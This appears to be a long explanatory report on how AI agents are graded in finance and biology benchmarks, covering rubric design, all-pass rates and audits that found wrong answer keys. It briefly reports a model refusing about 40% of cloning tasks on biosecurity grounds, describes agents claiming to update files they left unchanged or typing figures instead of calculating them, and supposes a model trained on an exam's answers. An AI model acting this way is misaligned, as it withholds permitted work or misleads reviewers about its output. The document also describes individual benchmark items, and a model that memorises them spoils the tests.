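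Vals AI compared how two models handled one modelling question, a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation, which values a company by adding up its expected future cash flows, each reduced to account for the delay in receiving it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns. It fetched the market data and two filings, extracted the inputs and then ran batches of calculations in parallel. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, took 34 turns, mostly because it did one calculation at a time. Nano's figures came close to the targets but fell outside the tolerances, so it failed most of the criteria. The strictness is defensible because a value that is 3% off may result from a wrong input, but it may also result from harmless rounding, and a reviewer can't distinguish the two from the final figure alone.

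Scores have risen quickly. The best model scored 52% when Vals AI first described v2, and nearly 58% in June. On 25 November, Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) listed scores on a revised version, v2.1, of 69.5% for Claude Fable 5.2, 68.6% for Gemini 4 Neon and 60.7% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The revision may account for part of the rise, but the June category scores are probably out of date.

### Did Centene owe a rebate?

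Vals AI requires each question to have one correct answer, with "no room for competing interpretations". But one of its published examples of how agents fail does not seem to meet this requirement.

The question is whether Centene, a large American health insurer, had to pay its customers a rebate under the Affordable Care Act in fiscal 2025 or 2020 and, "if not", in which of these years it came closer to owing one. The answer must also include Centene's medical loss ratios. This ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical care and quality improvement. The Act requires it to be at least 80% in plans for individuals and small employers, and 85% in plans for large employers. An insurer below the minimum must refund the difference to its customers.

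The agent said that Centene owed rebates for both years at the level of individual states and plans, but owed none if the whole company is treated as a single plan. The company's overall ratio was 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, both above the minimum, so on that second reading it came closer to owing a rebate in 2020. The rubric had two criteria, which required the agent to state that Centene did not owe a rebate in 2020 and did not owe one in 2025. The judges marked both as unmet. Vals AI printed 60 beneath the answer, apparently its score in percent. If so, neither criterion was a dealbreaker, but by missing both the agent lost 40% of the credit and any chance of an all-pass.

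The agent supported its "yes" with Centene's annual reports, citing liabilities for minimum medical loss ratios under the Act of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. It also cited a news report that a Centene subsidiary had to distribute $87.5 million in rebates in Missouri in September 2025. If these citations are accurate, companies in the Centene group owed rebates in both years.

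The law supports the agent's distinction. Regulators calculate rebates separately for each insurer, state and type of market, so a group with an overall ratio of 92% can still owe rebates in a state where its ratio was only 78%. The reference answer would be correct only if Centene had a single nationwide plan. Even then, the comparison with the 85% minimum would be rough, because the official ratio also counts spending on quality improvement, deducts certain taxes from premiums and averages three years. The phrase "in 2025" is also ambiguous, because the rebates paid that year were for earlier years. It could mean the year Centene paid or the year it spent too little.

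The best defence of the rubric is the phrase "if not", which suggests that the author wanted a comparison of the company-wide ratios. The agent supplied that comparison and reached the expected conclusion about 2020, but it failed because it also reported the rebates. Including them probably made the answer more useful to a client, so failing the agent for it seems wrong.

The design of v2 makes such cases likely. Vals AI wants questions to depend on industry conventions that the wording doesn't state, but also to have only one possible answer. These aims conflict whenever experts could reasonably apply more than one convention. One example can't show how many of the 927 questions have this problem, but each question that does lowers the highest possible all-pass rate, as LAB's unsolvable criteria did.

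Hu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *FINSEARCHCOMP* by defining the measure in the question, accepting a range of values where sources differ slightly, and avoiding measures that institutions calculate differently. After one expert writes a question and its answer, one or two others solve it without seeing that answer, and a senior expert settles any disagreement. A second analyst given the Centene question might well have answered yes, and the question's author would then have had to reword it.

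*FINAUTORUBRIC* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) allows more than one correct answer. When the evidence supports several conventions, its rubric lists an accepted value for each, and the agent has to follow one of them consistently. For Centene, one convention would lead to the state-level rebates and another to the company-wide ratios. This suits finance better because, as Lee and colleagues point out, institutions differ in their data, rules and definitions of what is material. It also makes rubrics harder to write, because the writer has to anticipate every legitimate convention and decide how to score an answer that, like the Centene one, uses two and labels them clearly.

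### Grading the steps

*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades how an agent derives its answer as well as the answer itself, because a partner who is told that Marlow is worth $90 million will want to know where the number came from. Fifty-two finance professionals, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors, wrote the benchmark's 928 questions, and twelve reviewers checked them. The 15,656 grading criteria include the choice of filing, the period, the accounting adjustments and the calculations. The judges see the agent's answer, its searches, the pages it retrieved and the code it ran.

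One question is how fast the yearly subscription revenue of Udemy's business division would grow under certain assumptions. The agent has to find the current revenue, $527.20 million, and the share of spending that Udemy retains from its large customers, 97%. It multiplies them to get $511.38 million, then adds $25 million from new customers to get $536.38 million, an increase of 1.74%. The nine grading criteria are worth 30 points in total, including 10 for the final percentage.

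An agent that does all this correctly but reports 1.7%, when the question asks for two decimal places, would earn 20 of the 30 points. An agent that uses the retention rate for all customers instead of large ones would earn only 4 points, for the current revenue, the new customers' $25 million and the step that adds them in. Both final answers are wrong, but a reviewer could correct the first in seconds, while the second answers a different question. Grading the steps can also show when an agent reached a correct figure by a wrong method or without a source.

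Step-by-step credit could penalise an agent for using a different but valid method. Wang and colleagues told their experts to include a step only if at least 95 out of 100 finance professionals would want it in any perfect answer. The experts applied this as a rule of thumb and did not poll 100 professionals. Step-by-step credit also rewards some very easy steps. For example, on a question about the software company Dayforce, an agent earns a point for identifying the company's stock-market symbol.

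Wang and colleagues tested ten models. The best earned 58.8% of the rubric points, and every model got the final answer right on fewer than 45% of the questions. On average, a model's rubric score was 16 points higher than its final-answer accuracy. The two measures mostly ranked the models in the same order. One exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 8.7 points on final answers but lost to it by 2.3 points on the rubric. Firms might therefore choose different models depending on whether they only need the final number or also have to audit it.

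Stronger models did better largely because they more often found the right inputs. The agents appeared weakest at calculation, but Wang and colleagues also looked only at attempts in which the agent had found all the right inputs and definitions. In those attempts, the models differed much less in how well they calculated, and the difficulty of the question mattered far more than the choice of model. The analysis sorted criteria automatically by their wording, and it doesn't prove what caused each failure. Still, it suggests that giving an agent a better calculator would help less than getting it to choose the right row of the right table.

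The absolute scores are weak evidence of how well agents would do ordinary analyst work. The experts kept a question only if at least two leading systems had failed it, including the financial research agent built by Rogo, the company behind the benchmark. The agents also had no proprietary databases and could not ask the person requesting the work to clarify the request.

### Grading the spreadsheet

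A partner usually receives a discounted cash flow valuation as an Excel workbook and will change its assumptions. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents can build workbooks that still work after such changes. It has 103 tasks from investment banking and private equity, and each would take an expert at least five hours from scratch. The agent gets a description of the business situation and the source files, and has to produce a complete financial model. If the task calls for optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, a single cell should switch the whole workbook between them.

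Each task comes in two modes. In template mode, the agent fills in an empty workbook and earns credit for every graded cell that matches the expert's version. In scratch mode, the agent designs the workbook itself, and an LLM judge grades it against a rubric with three kinds of criteria. *Numerical* criteria compare values with the expert's. In the sample task, an analysis of a software company's customers, one customer group's recurring revenue for December 2019 must be $24,640. *Formula* criteria check whether a cell's value is calculated from the correct inputs. *Presentation* criteria cover conventions such as blue type for figures entered by hand.

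In October 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, met 89% of the formula criteria and 81% of the presentation criteria, but only 64% of the numerical criteria. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even when one of those cells contains the wrong number. A workbook can therefore look professional and be built correctly but still reach wrong conclusions. This fits what Wang and colleagues found about inputs.

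The opposite fault is just as important, and checking the final answer can't reveal it. Suppose an agent types Marlow's correct value into a cell instead of calculating it. When the partner lowers the growth rate, the value doesn't change, and the partner may conclude that growth hardly matters. A formula criterion would catch the typed value. By contrast, if the formulas are sound and one input is wrong, correcting that input also corrects every figure that depends on it.

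Agents did best at summarising data and worst at long chains of calculation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, but 70% on both discounted cash flow models and models of leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer pays for a company largely with borrowed money. In a buyout model, each year's debt affects the interest due, and the interest reduces the cash left to repay debt, so an early error carries into later years.

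In the breakdown by type of criterion, Claude Haiku 5.5 had the highest numerical score of any model (69%) and scored 87% for formulas and 81% for presentation, but its total in scratch mode was only 53.5%. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the breakdown leaves out some of its failed attempts.

Scores also depend heavily on the grading mode. Grok 4.5 scored 67.3% in scratch mode and 38.3% in template mode on the same business problems. Template mode requires the right value in an exact place, which may matter a great deal to a bank with fixed templates but very little to anyone else. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest combined score, 76.67%, and by late November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 77.4% on a version with a new judge. A workbook that meets three quarters of its criteria may still give the wrong price for the company, and Vals AI warns that high scores represent "substantial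 but incomplete work, not … client-ready deliverables".

### Several documents that must agree

Bankers usually deliver a workbook together with slides and a memo, and the figures must match across all of them. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes BankerToolBench, which tests this on 100 workflows of junior investment bankers. A workflow takes a banker five hours on average. The agent receives a folder of files and has access to market data, SEC filings and company logos. It must produce finished Excel, PowerPoint, Word or PDF files.

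Dücker and colleagues took 24 of the tasks for BankerVerifierBench, a dataset for testing automatic graders, and each task's rubric has between 67 and 128 criteria. About 37% of the criteria concern whether individual figures are copied or calculated correctly. Another 26% concern appearance and labels. About 9% require the grader to trace a value from one place to another, for instance from a sheet in the workbook to a chart in the presentation. These criteria catch errors that checking only the final answer would miss. If an agent corrects Marlow's debt in the workbook after making the slides, the answer may be right, but the client's board will see the old figure.

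APEX-Agents also grades agents' files, using tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. According to Dücker and colleagues, its grader, Archipelago, compares the files before and after the task, extracts the contents of any that changed, and has an LLM judge assess each criterion separately. This kind of grading can show that an agent reported updating a forecast but left the file unchanged. It can also detect a change that the agent never mentioned, if a criterion covers it.

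However, Archipelago does not open the files as a banker would. Dücker and colleagues point out that a conversion to text can lose the structure of formulas, the layout and the links between files. If only the displayed values survive, a typed figure and a calculated one look identical. The rubric may demand a working model, but the grader must be able to inspect the formulas to enforce it. (Other testers have rerun APEX-Agents, and their results show how much its scores depend on the set-up.)

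Like LAB, these benchmarks end when the agent delivers its files, although the formula criteria at least test whether a workbook is ready for a partner to change.

### Retired at 73%

In August 2026, Vals AI stopped running new models on CorpFin, an older benchmark that tests models on credit agreements. These are the contracts under which banks lend to large companies, and they are often more than 200 pages long. The model receives part or all of an agreement and answers a question about it, such as how much the borrower may borrow on the first day. Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026) gives saturation as the reason for stopping, although the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 73.19%.

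CorpFin was saturated only in the sense that it evidently no longer separated models that differ greatly on harder financial work, since scores were still well below 100%. Inkling Small, a cheap model, scored 69.6% on CorpFin and GPT-5.5 scored 68.4%, but on the Excel Modeling Benchmark they scored 31.8% and 64.5%. Vals AI replaced CorpFin with the Excel benchmark in its index. The newest models were still improving a little on CorpFin, where Claude Opus 5 was 6.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

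The remaining 27% could be real mistakes, though some may come from the test itself. Questions that combine several sections of an agreement are among the hardest, and tables often come out garbled when software converts a PDF to text. But the test's experts also included questions of opinion, such as whether a contract defines a company's earnings in an unusual way. Bankers could disagree about that, just as partners could about LAB's severity ratings.

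Vals AI also changed the judge in November 2025, which may or may not be why DeepSeek R1's score fell between leaderboards. An earlier leaderboard, Vals AI's *CorpFin (v2) Benchmark*, put the model first with 63.1%, while the final one lists it at 54.12%. That nine-point difference is about as large as the gap between first and fortieth place on the final leaderboard.

The retirement therefore doesn't mean that models have mastered credit agreements. The best models may be nearly as good at this task as the experts who wrote it, if most of the remaining failures come from bad questions. If most are real errors, a model still misreads a loan contract on about one question in four. A bank could find out by having its own credit lawyers regrade a sample of the failed answers against the agreements.

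## How biology benchmarks are built and how sound their answer keys are

Biologists can sometimes settle a disputed reference answer by computing it, which is a better check than going back to the documents and the conventions for reading them, as people do in law and finance. Software can simulate whether two short strands of DNA will copy a chosen gene, and anyone with the same data can rerun a statistical test. Other answers come from published papers, which often disagree. For some of the most important questions, such as whether a drug works, only an experiment can prove the answer, but experiments can take months and benchmark developers rarely run them.

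Mistakes in biology are also easy to miss. *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), from Phylo, which sells an AI agent for biologists, points out that a flawed analysis still produces a tidy chart and a list of genes, whereas bad software crashes. The people who write answer keys can make the same hard-to-spot mistakes as the agents, and several audits since 2025 have found many such mistakes in the keys.

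### Papers, protocols and DNA sequences

LAB-Bench, published in 2024, was one of the first tests of everyday research skills in biology, and it used multiple-choice questions. Its harder successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has 1,912 tasks. Models have to write out their answers and, in many tasks, also find the right paper, patent or database entry. They scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of LAB-Bench.

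Contractors with a doctorate in biology or a related field, or studying for one, wrote most of the literature questions. They had to make sure that each question could be answered only from the intended source and that no other source contradicted the answer. The second rule is important because papers in the field disagree, but question writers can only check the papers they know about.

In the protocol tasks, an expert takes a set of laboratory instructions, plants an error that would ruin the result and asks what went wrong. An invented example uses PCR, the standard method of copying a stretch of DNA, which starts by heating the DNA to about 95°C to separate its two strands. If the expert changes this to 55°C, the strands stay together and the DNA isn't copied. The model has to identify the wrong temperature. It is told to name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest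 several changes.

An LLM judge grades the protocol and literature answers, but the tasks on DNA sequences don't need one. For example, a model may have to design primers, the short strands that mark where PCR starts copying. Many designs would work, so Laurent and colleagues wrote code that simulates the PCR with the model's primers and checks the product. They did the same for 14 tasks in which the model plans how to join pieces of DNA.

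GPT-5.2 with search and code tools has the highest average score on the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, at 60.9%. Edison Scientific builds AI agents for research and employs most of the benchmark's authors. The best score was 93.3% on questions about clinical trials but only 36.8% on questions about the supplementary files that accompany papers. Finding the source is often harder than reading it. The best model correctly answered 66.3% of the questions about figures when it was given the image, but 42.6% when it had to find the paper first. The leaderboard was last updated in March 2026, according to Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page, so newer models would probably do better.

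A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer. When testers reran the 14 cloning tasks with GPT-5.2, it solved four (28.6%). It declined about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds, according to Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* page, so it solved about half of those it attempted.

### Analysing a dataset

BixBench tests whether an agent can analyse biological data. FutureHouse, a research organisation that also builds such agents, started with analyses that scientists had already completed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions about each analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected them, leaving 296 questions. The agent gets the data and must reach the same answer as the scientists' analysis. One question depends on which genetic variants in a dataset count as benign. In the original study, the best agents answered about one in five questions correctly.

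*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers one kind of data, measurements of gene activity at known positions in a tissue. Its 146 problems come from real analyses. In each problem, the agent gets the data as they stood just before one step of the analysis, and a fixed program checks its result. In one, the agent has to use the activity of a collagen gene to find the spots on a tissue slide that contain bone, then calculate the correlation between the activity of two other genes in those spots. The models of late 2025 solved between 20% and 38% of the problems, and their scores depended heavily on the harness.

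Terminal-Bench-Science uses longer tasks from researchers' own work, and 19 of its 70 tasks are in the life sciences. In one, the agent receives images of melanoma tumours from patients who had immunotherapy. It has to identify the cell types, map each tumour's edge, and compare how far immune cells had moved into the tumours of patients who responded and those who didn't. Automated tests then check the files the agent produced. Terminal-Bench, the project behind the benchmark, kept only 70 of 920 proposed tasks, partly because reviewers rejected any that current models could already do easily.

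The best model completed 30% of the tasks at the launch in August 2026, but that figure mostly reflects how hard the reviewers made the test. Scores had risen by October, when the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* showed that GPT-6 Astra completed the task in 68.1% of all attempts and 59.6% of those in the life sciences. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task in 54.4% of its life science attempts. Each model made only 57 attempts in the life sciences, so the gap between these two could easily be chance.

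*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) has the largest assignments, with each of its 20 tasks based on a whole published study. The agent gets the raw data, the research question and the methods to use, and has to produce the tables behind the paper's findings. One task, for example, asks how certain proteins affect gene activity in fruit fly cells. A program compares the agent's tables with the published ones, for a total of 138 outputs across the benchmark. An attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and scores averaged 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 52.3%, on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* leaderboard (2026).

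Agents do better on shorter investigations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first in November, with 81.11%, on Vals AI's leaderboard for *BioMysteryBench* (2026), which also tests data analysis.

### What experienced virologists know

Some laboratory knowledge is hard to find in papers because people learn it by doing the work. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this knowledge with questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A comparable question from another field might show a stained tissue slide with dark patches and ask which preparation step caused them.

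Virology experts wrote and reviewed the test's 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test to assess an AI model called Beam. Human experts answered 21.1% of the other 107 questions correctly. Beam's developers rank Beam among the highest-scoring models, but they describe the test as a measure of knowledge, not of what someone could carry out.

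Experts scored a surprisingly low 21% on a test that experts wrote. The questions may need experience so specialised that few virologists have all of it, and some answers may reflect the habits of one laboratory. The baseline alone can't distinguish these explanations. A model that outscores the experts knows more of these particular answers, but that doesn't make it a better virologist. Only a trial at a laboratory bench, like one that researchers have run with novices, can test whether that knowledge helps anyone do the work.

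### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025, is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions on which AI companies often report their scores. FutureHouse audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that have no images. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, an AI agent searched the literature for evidence on each official answer, and independent experts also reviewed the questions. About 30% of the answers contradicted peer-reviewed papers, about 50% had support, and about 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of contradicted answers more exactly at 29% and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

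*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the exam team's own later check, in which experts reviewed a sample and disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as wrong, the figure rises to 25%. Most of the difference between the team's 18% and FutureHouse's 29% could therefore come from how each group decided that an answer was wrong. FutureHouse asked whether a published paper contradicts the answer, while the 18% figure requires more than one expert's objection. Both groups had an interest in the result, since FutureHouse builds agents that search the literature and the exam team was defending its own test.

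Even a careful reader can struggle to tell whether an answer is wrong. In the online discussion *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a reader disputed an answer about what snakeflies, a group of insects, eat, arguing that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, so there can be no record of one eating the species in question. But the discussion also cites the *Encyclopedia of Insects*, which says that people introduced snakeflies to New Zealand, where they failed to establish themselves.

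The way the organisers chose questions probably explains much of the problem. They kept a question only if leading models got it wrong, and told reviewers that they need not fully check an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and that models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. But almost all of the 50 faulty questions stay in, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

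The same effect probably raised the share of wrong answers in BigFinanceBench, which also kept only questions that leading systems had failed.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam. Experts checked each question and answer, and several models attempted each question eight times to help identify official answers that looked doubtful. The team approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so the share of wrong answers is lower than the 73% of questions that were revised or classed as uncertain.

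The models' scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average across the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the set. Phan and colleagues now also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they can keep correcting.

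### What wrong keys do to a score

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and m the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then:

Observed score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

If a model never matches a wrong key, m is zero and the highest possible score is 1 − e. The table shows this case with e set to 18% and 29%, the figures from the two reviews of Humanity's Last Exam.

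| Share of wrong keys | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time | Score of a model that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 85.5% | 76% |
| 18% | 82% | 73.8% | 65.6% |
| 29% | 71% | 63.9% | 56.8% |

Wrong keys lower every score and shrink the differences between models. The true scores of the two imperfect models differ by 10 points, but when 29% of the keys are wrong, their measured scores differ by only 7.1 points, which a tester could more easily mistake for noise.

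Wrong answer keys can even reverse a ranking. With 29% of the keys wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time and matches none of the wrong keys scores 63.9% (0.71 × 90%). A weaker model that is right on only 70% of the sound questions, but was trained on the exam's answers and matches half of the wrong keys, scores 64.2% (0.71 × 70% + 0.29 × 50%). A score above 71% is a warning sign, because a model can reach it only by matching some of the wrong keys.

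These figures apply when each question has one answer. When a task requires several answers, one error in the key can make an agent fail the whole task, as one defective criterion does in LAB.

### Faults in BixBench and SpatialBench

Phylo tested four agents on BixBench in early 2026 and thought the scores were too low, because users found the same agents helpful. Its staff reviewed the failures and found that some came from real gaps in knowledge. For example, agents sometimes confused genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active. Many other failures came from faults in the benchmark. Some questions didn't contain enough information to reach the expected answer, and some reference answers were wrong, for instance because the original analyst had used a different file from the one named in the question.

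Phylo and several outside experts then compiled BixBench-Verified-50, a set of 50 questions. They dropped some faulty questions entirely and repaired others. The same four agents did much better on it:

| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified 50 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab (Phylo's own) | 52.2% | 88.7% | 36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 35.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 25.8 |
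| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 22.8 |

Each agent's score on the full set was between 54% and 63% of its score on the verified set. If the two sets were otherwise equally hard and the agents earned nothing on faulty questions, the formula implies that 37% to 46% of BixBench was faulty. This rough estimate is consistent with the review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that the reviewers had to revise 17 of the 50 questions they kept, after discarding others.

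Biomni Lab's lead over Claude Code also grew from 12.7 to 23.4 points, roughly as the formula predicts. Phylo had a commercial interest in that lead and chose which questions to repair, so the size of the lead is somewhat suspect. The general rise in scores is more believable, since competing agents also gained 23 to 36 points. Changing the questions raised Claude Code's score by 25.8 points, whereas its score on the full set was only about 18 points above the original study's best result of roughly 21%. The preprint *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* reports that agents had nearly reached the maximum score on the verified set by April 2026.

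*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* counts 24 separate problems in the 17 revised questions, and 21 of them concern the wording of the instructions. The question about benign variants, for instance, didn't specify whether to include those labelled "likely benign". The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), based on a manual audit of 205 BixBench tasks, describes another question about genes "across all comparisons", which could mean genes that changed in every comparison or in any of them. The two readings can give very different numbers, and both calculations would be correct.

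LatchBio, which developed SpatialBench, had human experts attempt all of its problems, by then 159, without seeing the answers. *Human Verification of SpatialBench* reports that six experts reached the expected answer on 94 problems, or 59%. A larger group then tried the other 65 and solved 21. The 115 solved problems make up the verified set. Models scored an average of 11.6 points higher on this set, and their ranking stayed the same.

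On the bone problem, the expert reached the same biological conclusion as the answer key but failed. The expert found 735 spots with bone and a correlation of 0.85 between the two genes, while the key had 762 spots and a correlation of 0.62. The correlation depends strongly on how the analyst adjusts the raw counts, and the program accepted too narrow a range.

Some of the 44 problems that nobody solved may be sound. Some experts were short of time in the first round, when they had to solve five or six problems a day. When LatchBio gave the second group ten problems that the first group had solved, the second group failed two. Part of the 11.6-point rise may therefore come from removing problems that were sound but hard.

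### Where code settles the answer and where experts do

Checking answers with code removes one source of error, because a program always gives the same verdict on the same answer, while an LLM judge might not. But someone still has to decide which answers the program should accept. The Bioinfoysis audit found that rerunning BixBench's official analysis can reproduce the stored answer exactly even when that answer doesn't address the question. New versions of software and databases can also change a result after the answer key is set.

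Simulated PCR is the strongest case for grading with code, because the program tests whether the primers would work in simulation instead of comparing them with someone's preferred design. It can't show that the PCR would succeed in a real tube. Finance has a similar check, in which a tester changes an assumption in a workbook and sees whether the valuation updates correctly.

Data analysis is closer to the rest of finance, in that competent people can apply different definitions to the same question. "Benign" caused this problem in BixBench, as "rebate" did in the Centene question. The Bioinfoysis audit recommends accepting several answers or a range of values for such questions, much as FinAutoRubric does for accounting conventions. Koch and colleagues avoid the problem in BixBench3 by telling the agent which methods to use. This makes the comparison with the published tables fairer, but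 the agent no longer has to choose a method, which is a large part of a scientist's job. Experts also helped decide how similar the agent's table must be to the published one to pass. Any mistakes in the original papers become mistakes in the answer key.

The answer keys for other biology tasks depend on expert opinion as much as those in law do. In one part of LABBench2, the model has to identify why a panel of medical experts excluded a study from a review. The reference answer is the panel's reason, although another panel might have given a different one.

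LifeSciBench grades 750 research tasks with expert-written rubrics, as the legal and finance benchmarks do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the rubric's credit. Liu, Ho and colleagues found in *LifeSciBench* that, even with this lenient rule, the best model passed only 36.1% of the tasks and 171 tasks were not passed by any model. An auditor should start with those 171, because a task that every model fails is either very hard or faulty.

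Phylo would rather grade the steps of an analysis, as BigFinanceBench does, so that an agent with a sensible but different method still gets credit. Its first trial of this approach had only 15 tasks. Grading steps also makes the benchmark more dependent on experts, who have to decide which methods are sensible.

Experiments can settle questions that experts can't, and a few testers have used experimental results as the answer key. *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict how real experiments turned out. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Even when the models reported very high confidence, they were right only about 20% of the time, so a laboratory could not use their confidence to decide which experiments to skip.

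## What an all-pass rate measures, worked through in numbers

Even with a sound answer key, benchmark designers have to decide how much credit to give nearly complete work. LifeSciBench passes an answer that earns 70% of the credit, while LAB fails a memo that misses one criterion out of sixty. In November 2026, the leading model on Vals AI's version of LAB met 96.3% of the criteria but completed only 27.1% of the tasks. Depending on which figure they saw, readers given only one might think the agent could replace an associate or that it was nearly useless.

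### The argument over all-or-nothing grading

Grupen and colleagues defend LAB's rule by arguing that a report that finds eight of the ten risks in a deal isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price, force the team to redo its analysis before closing, or surface after the deal has closed. The Marlow memo that leaves out the landlord's consent has this defect, however good the rest is. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Their rubrics contain only requirements they consider essential, about four per task and never more than ten.

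In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026), Tyler Alexander prefers to ask whether an experienced lawyer could use the work as a starting point without redoing the core of it. Alexander is responsible for the reliability of CoCounsel, a competing legal agent from Thomson Reuters. His reviewers judge whether the work is correct, complete, readable and fit for use. By that test, a draft with two small gaps can be useful, and one that meets every rubric criterion can be poor if, for example, it states the right legal standard, as the rubric requires, but barely applies it to the facts.

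As with the two Marlow memos, the right measure depends on who reads the work next. All-pass grading suits a memo that goes straight to the client, and Alexander's test suits a draft that a lawyer will check. Harvey mainly has reviewed work in mind. Grupen and colleagues want LAB to help lawyers move to "delegate and review", and LawNext describes the intended use the same way. For such drafts, the all-pass rate is the share in which a perfect reviewer would find nothing to correct. That is a stricter standard than a firm needs if it is paying for the review anyway.

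Harvey's example of the ten risks also differs from LAB's scoring, which counts criteria rather than issues. The Crestview task has nine legal issues but 57 criteria. An agent that overlooks one issue completely would miss four to nine criteria, and an agent that finds all nine issues but gets one severity rating wrong would miss one criterion, yet both would fail the task. The example is a good argument for requiring an agent to find every issue, but a weaker one for requiring it to meet every criterion.

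Harvey trained its own model, Tenet, with a less strict measure, which rewarded each attempt for the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect score. This is consistent with using a stricter measure for evaluation, because training has to reward small improvements. But the number of issues solved would be worth publishing for finished models too, since it fits Harvey's argument better than either of the usual scores.

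### From 96% of criteria to 27% of tasks

Suppose a task has n criteria and an agent has the same chance p of meeting each one, whatever happens on the others. Then:

Chance of meeting every criterion = pⁿ

With p = 0.963 and n = 60 (roughly LAB's average), the result is 0.963⁶⁰, or about 10%. The leading model completed 27% of tasks. The table makes the same comparison for other results, including some from *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. LAB-AA is its own version of LAB.

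| Model and test | Criteria per task | Share of criteria met | All-pass rate if criteria were independent | Actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, LAB (Vals AI) | about 60 | 96.3% | 10% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, LAB (Vals AI) | about 60 | 94.6% | 4% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, LAB-AA | about 60 | 91.1% | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Legal Research Bench | 9.4 | 85.4% (by weight) | 23% | 42.9% |
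| Gemini 3 Flash, APEX-Agents | 4.1 | 39.5% | 2% | 24.0% |

The actual rate is higher in every row, partly because a few tasks account for many of the missed criteria. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) gives an extreme example from tests of an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on LAB. The model sometimes wrote a sound analysis but saved it under the wrong filename, left it in a scratch folder or never wrote the final file. The judge only read files with the right name in the right place, so the model could fail every criterion at once.

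A few such failures can raise the all-pass rate a lot when the criterion-pass rate stays the same. Take 100 tasks with 60 criteria each. An agent that meets 96.3% of the criteria misses 222 out of 6,000. If those misses fall at random, about 10 tasks come out complete. If the agent instead loses one file and fails all 60 criteria for that task, only 162 misses remain for the other 99 tasks, and about 19 come out complete. With two lost files, about 34 do. The criterion-pass rate is 96.3% in all three cases. A strong model may rarely lose files, but an unusually hard task has a similar effect.

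Differences in rubric length also raise the all-pass rate above the simple estimate. If half of the tasks had 20 criteria and the other half had 100, the average would still be 60. An agent that met each criterion with a probability of 96.3% would complete 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or 25% overall, which is already close to the actual 27%. The longest rubric in the public part of LAB has 194 criteria, according to Hugging Face, and the same agent would complete a task that long less than once in a thousand attempts.

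Either explanation could account for most of the gap, and it's impossible to tell from the two published averages how much each contributes. An agent that meets 96.3% of the criteria could have an all-pass rate of zero if it missed two or three on every task, or of 96% if it met none of the criteria on a few tasks and all of them on the rest.

### How close the failures come

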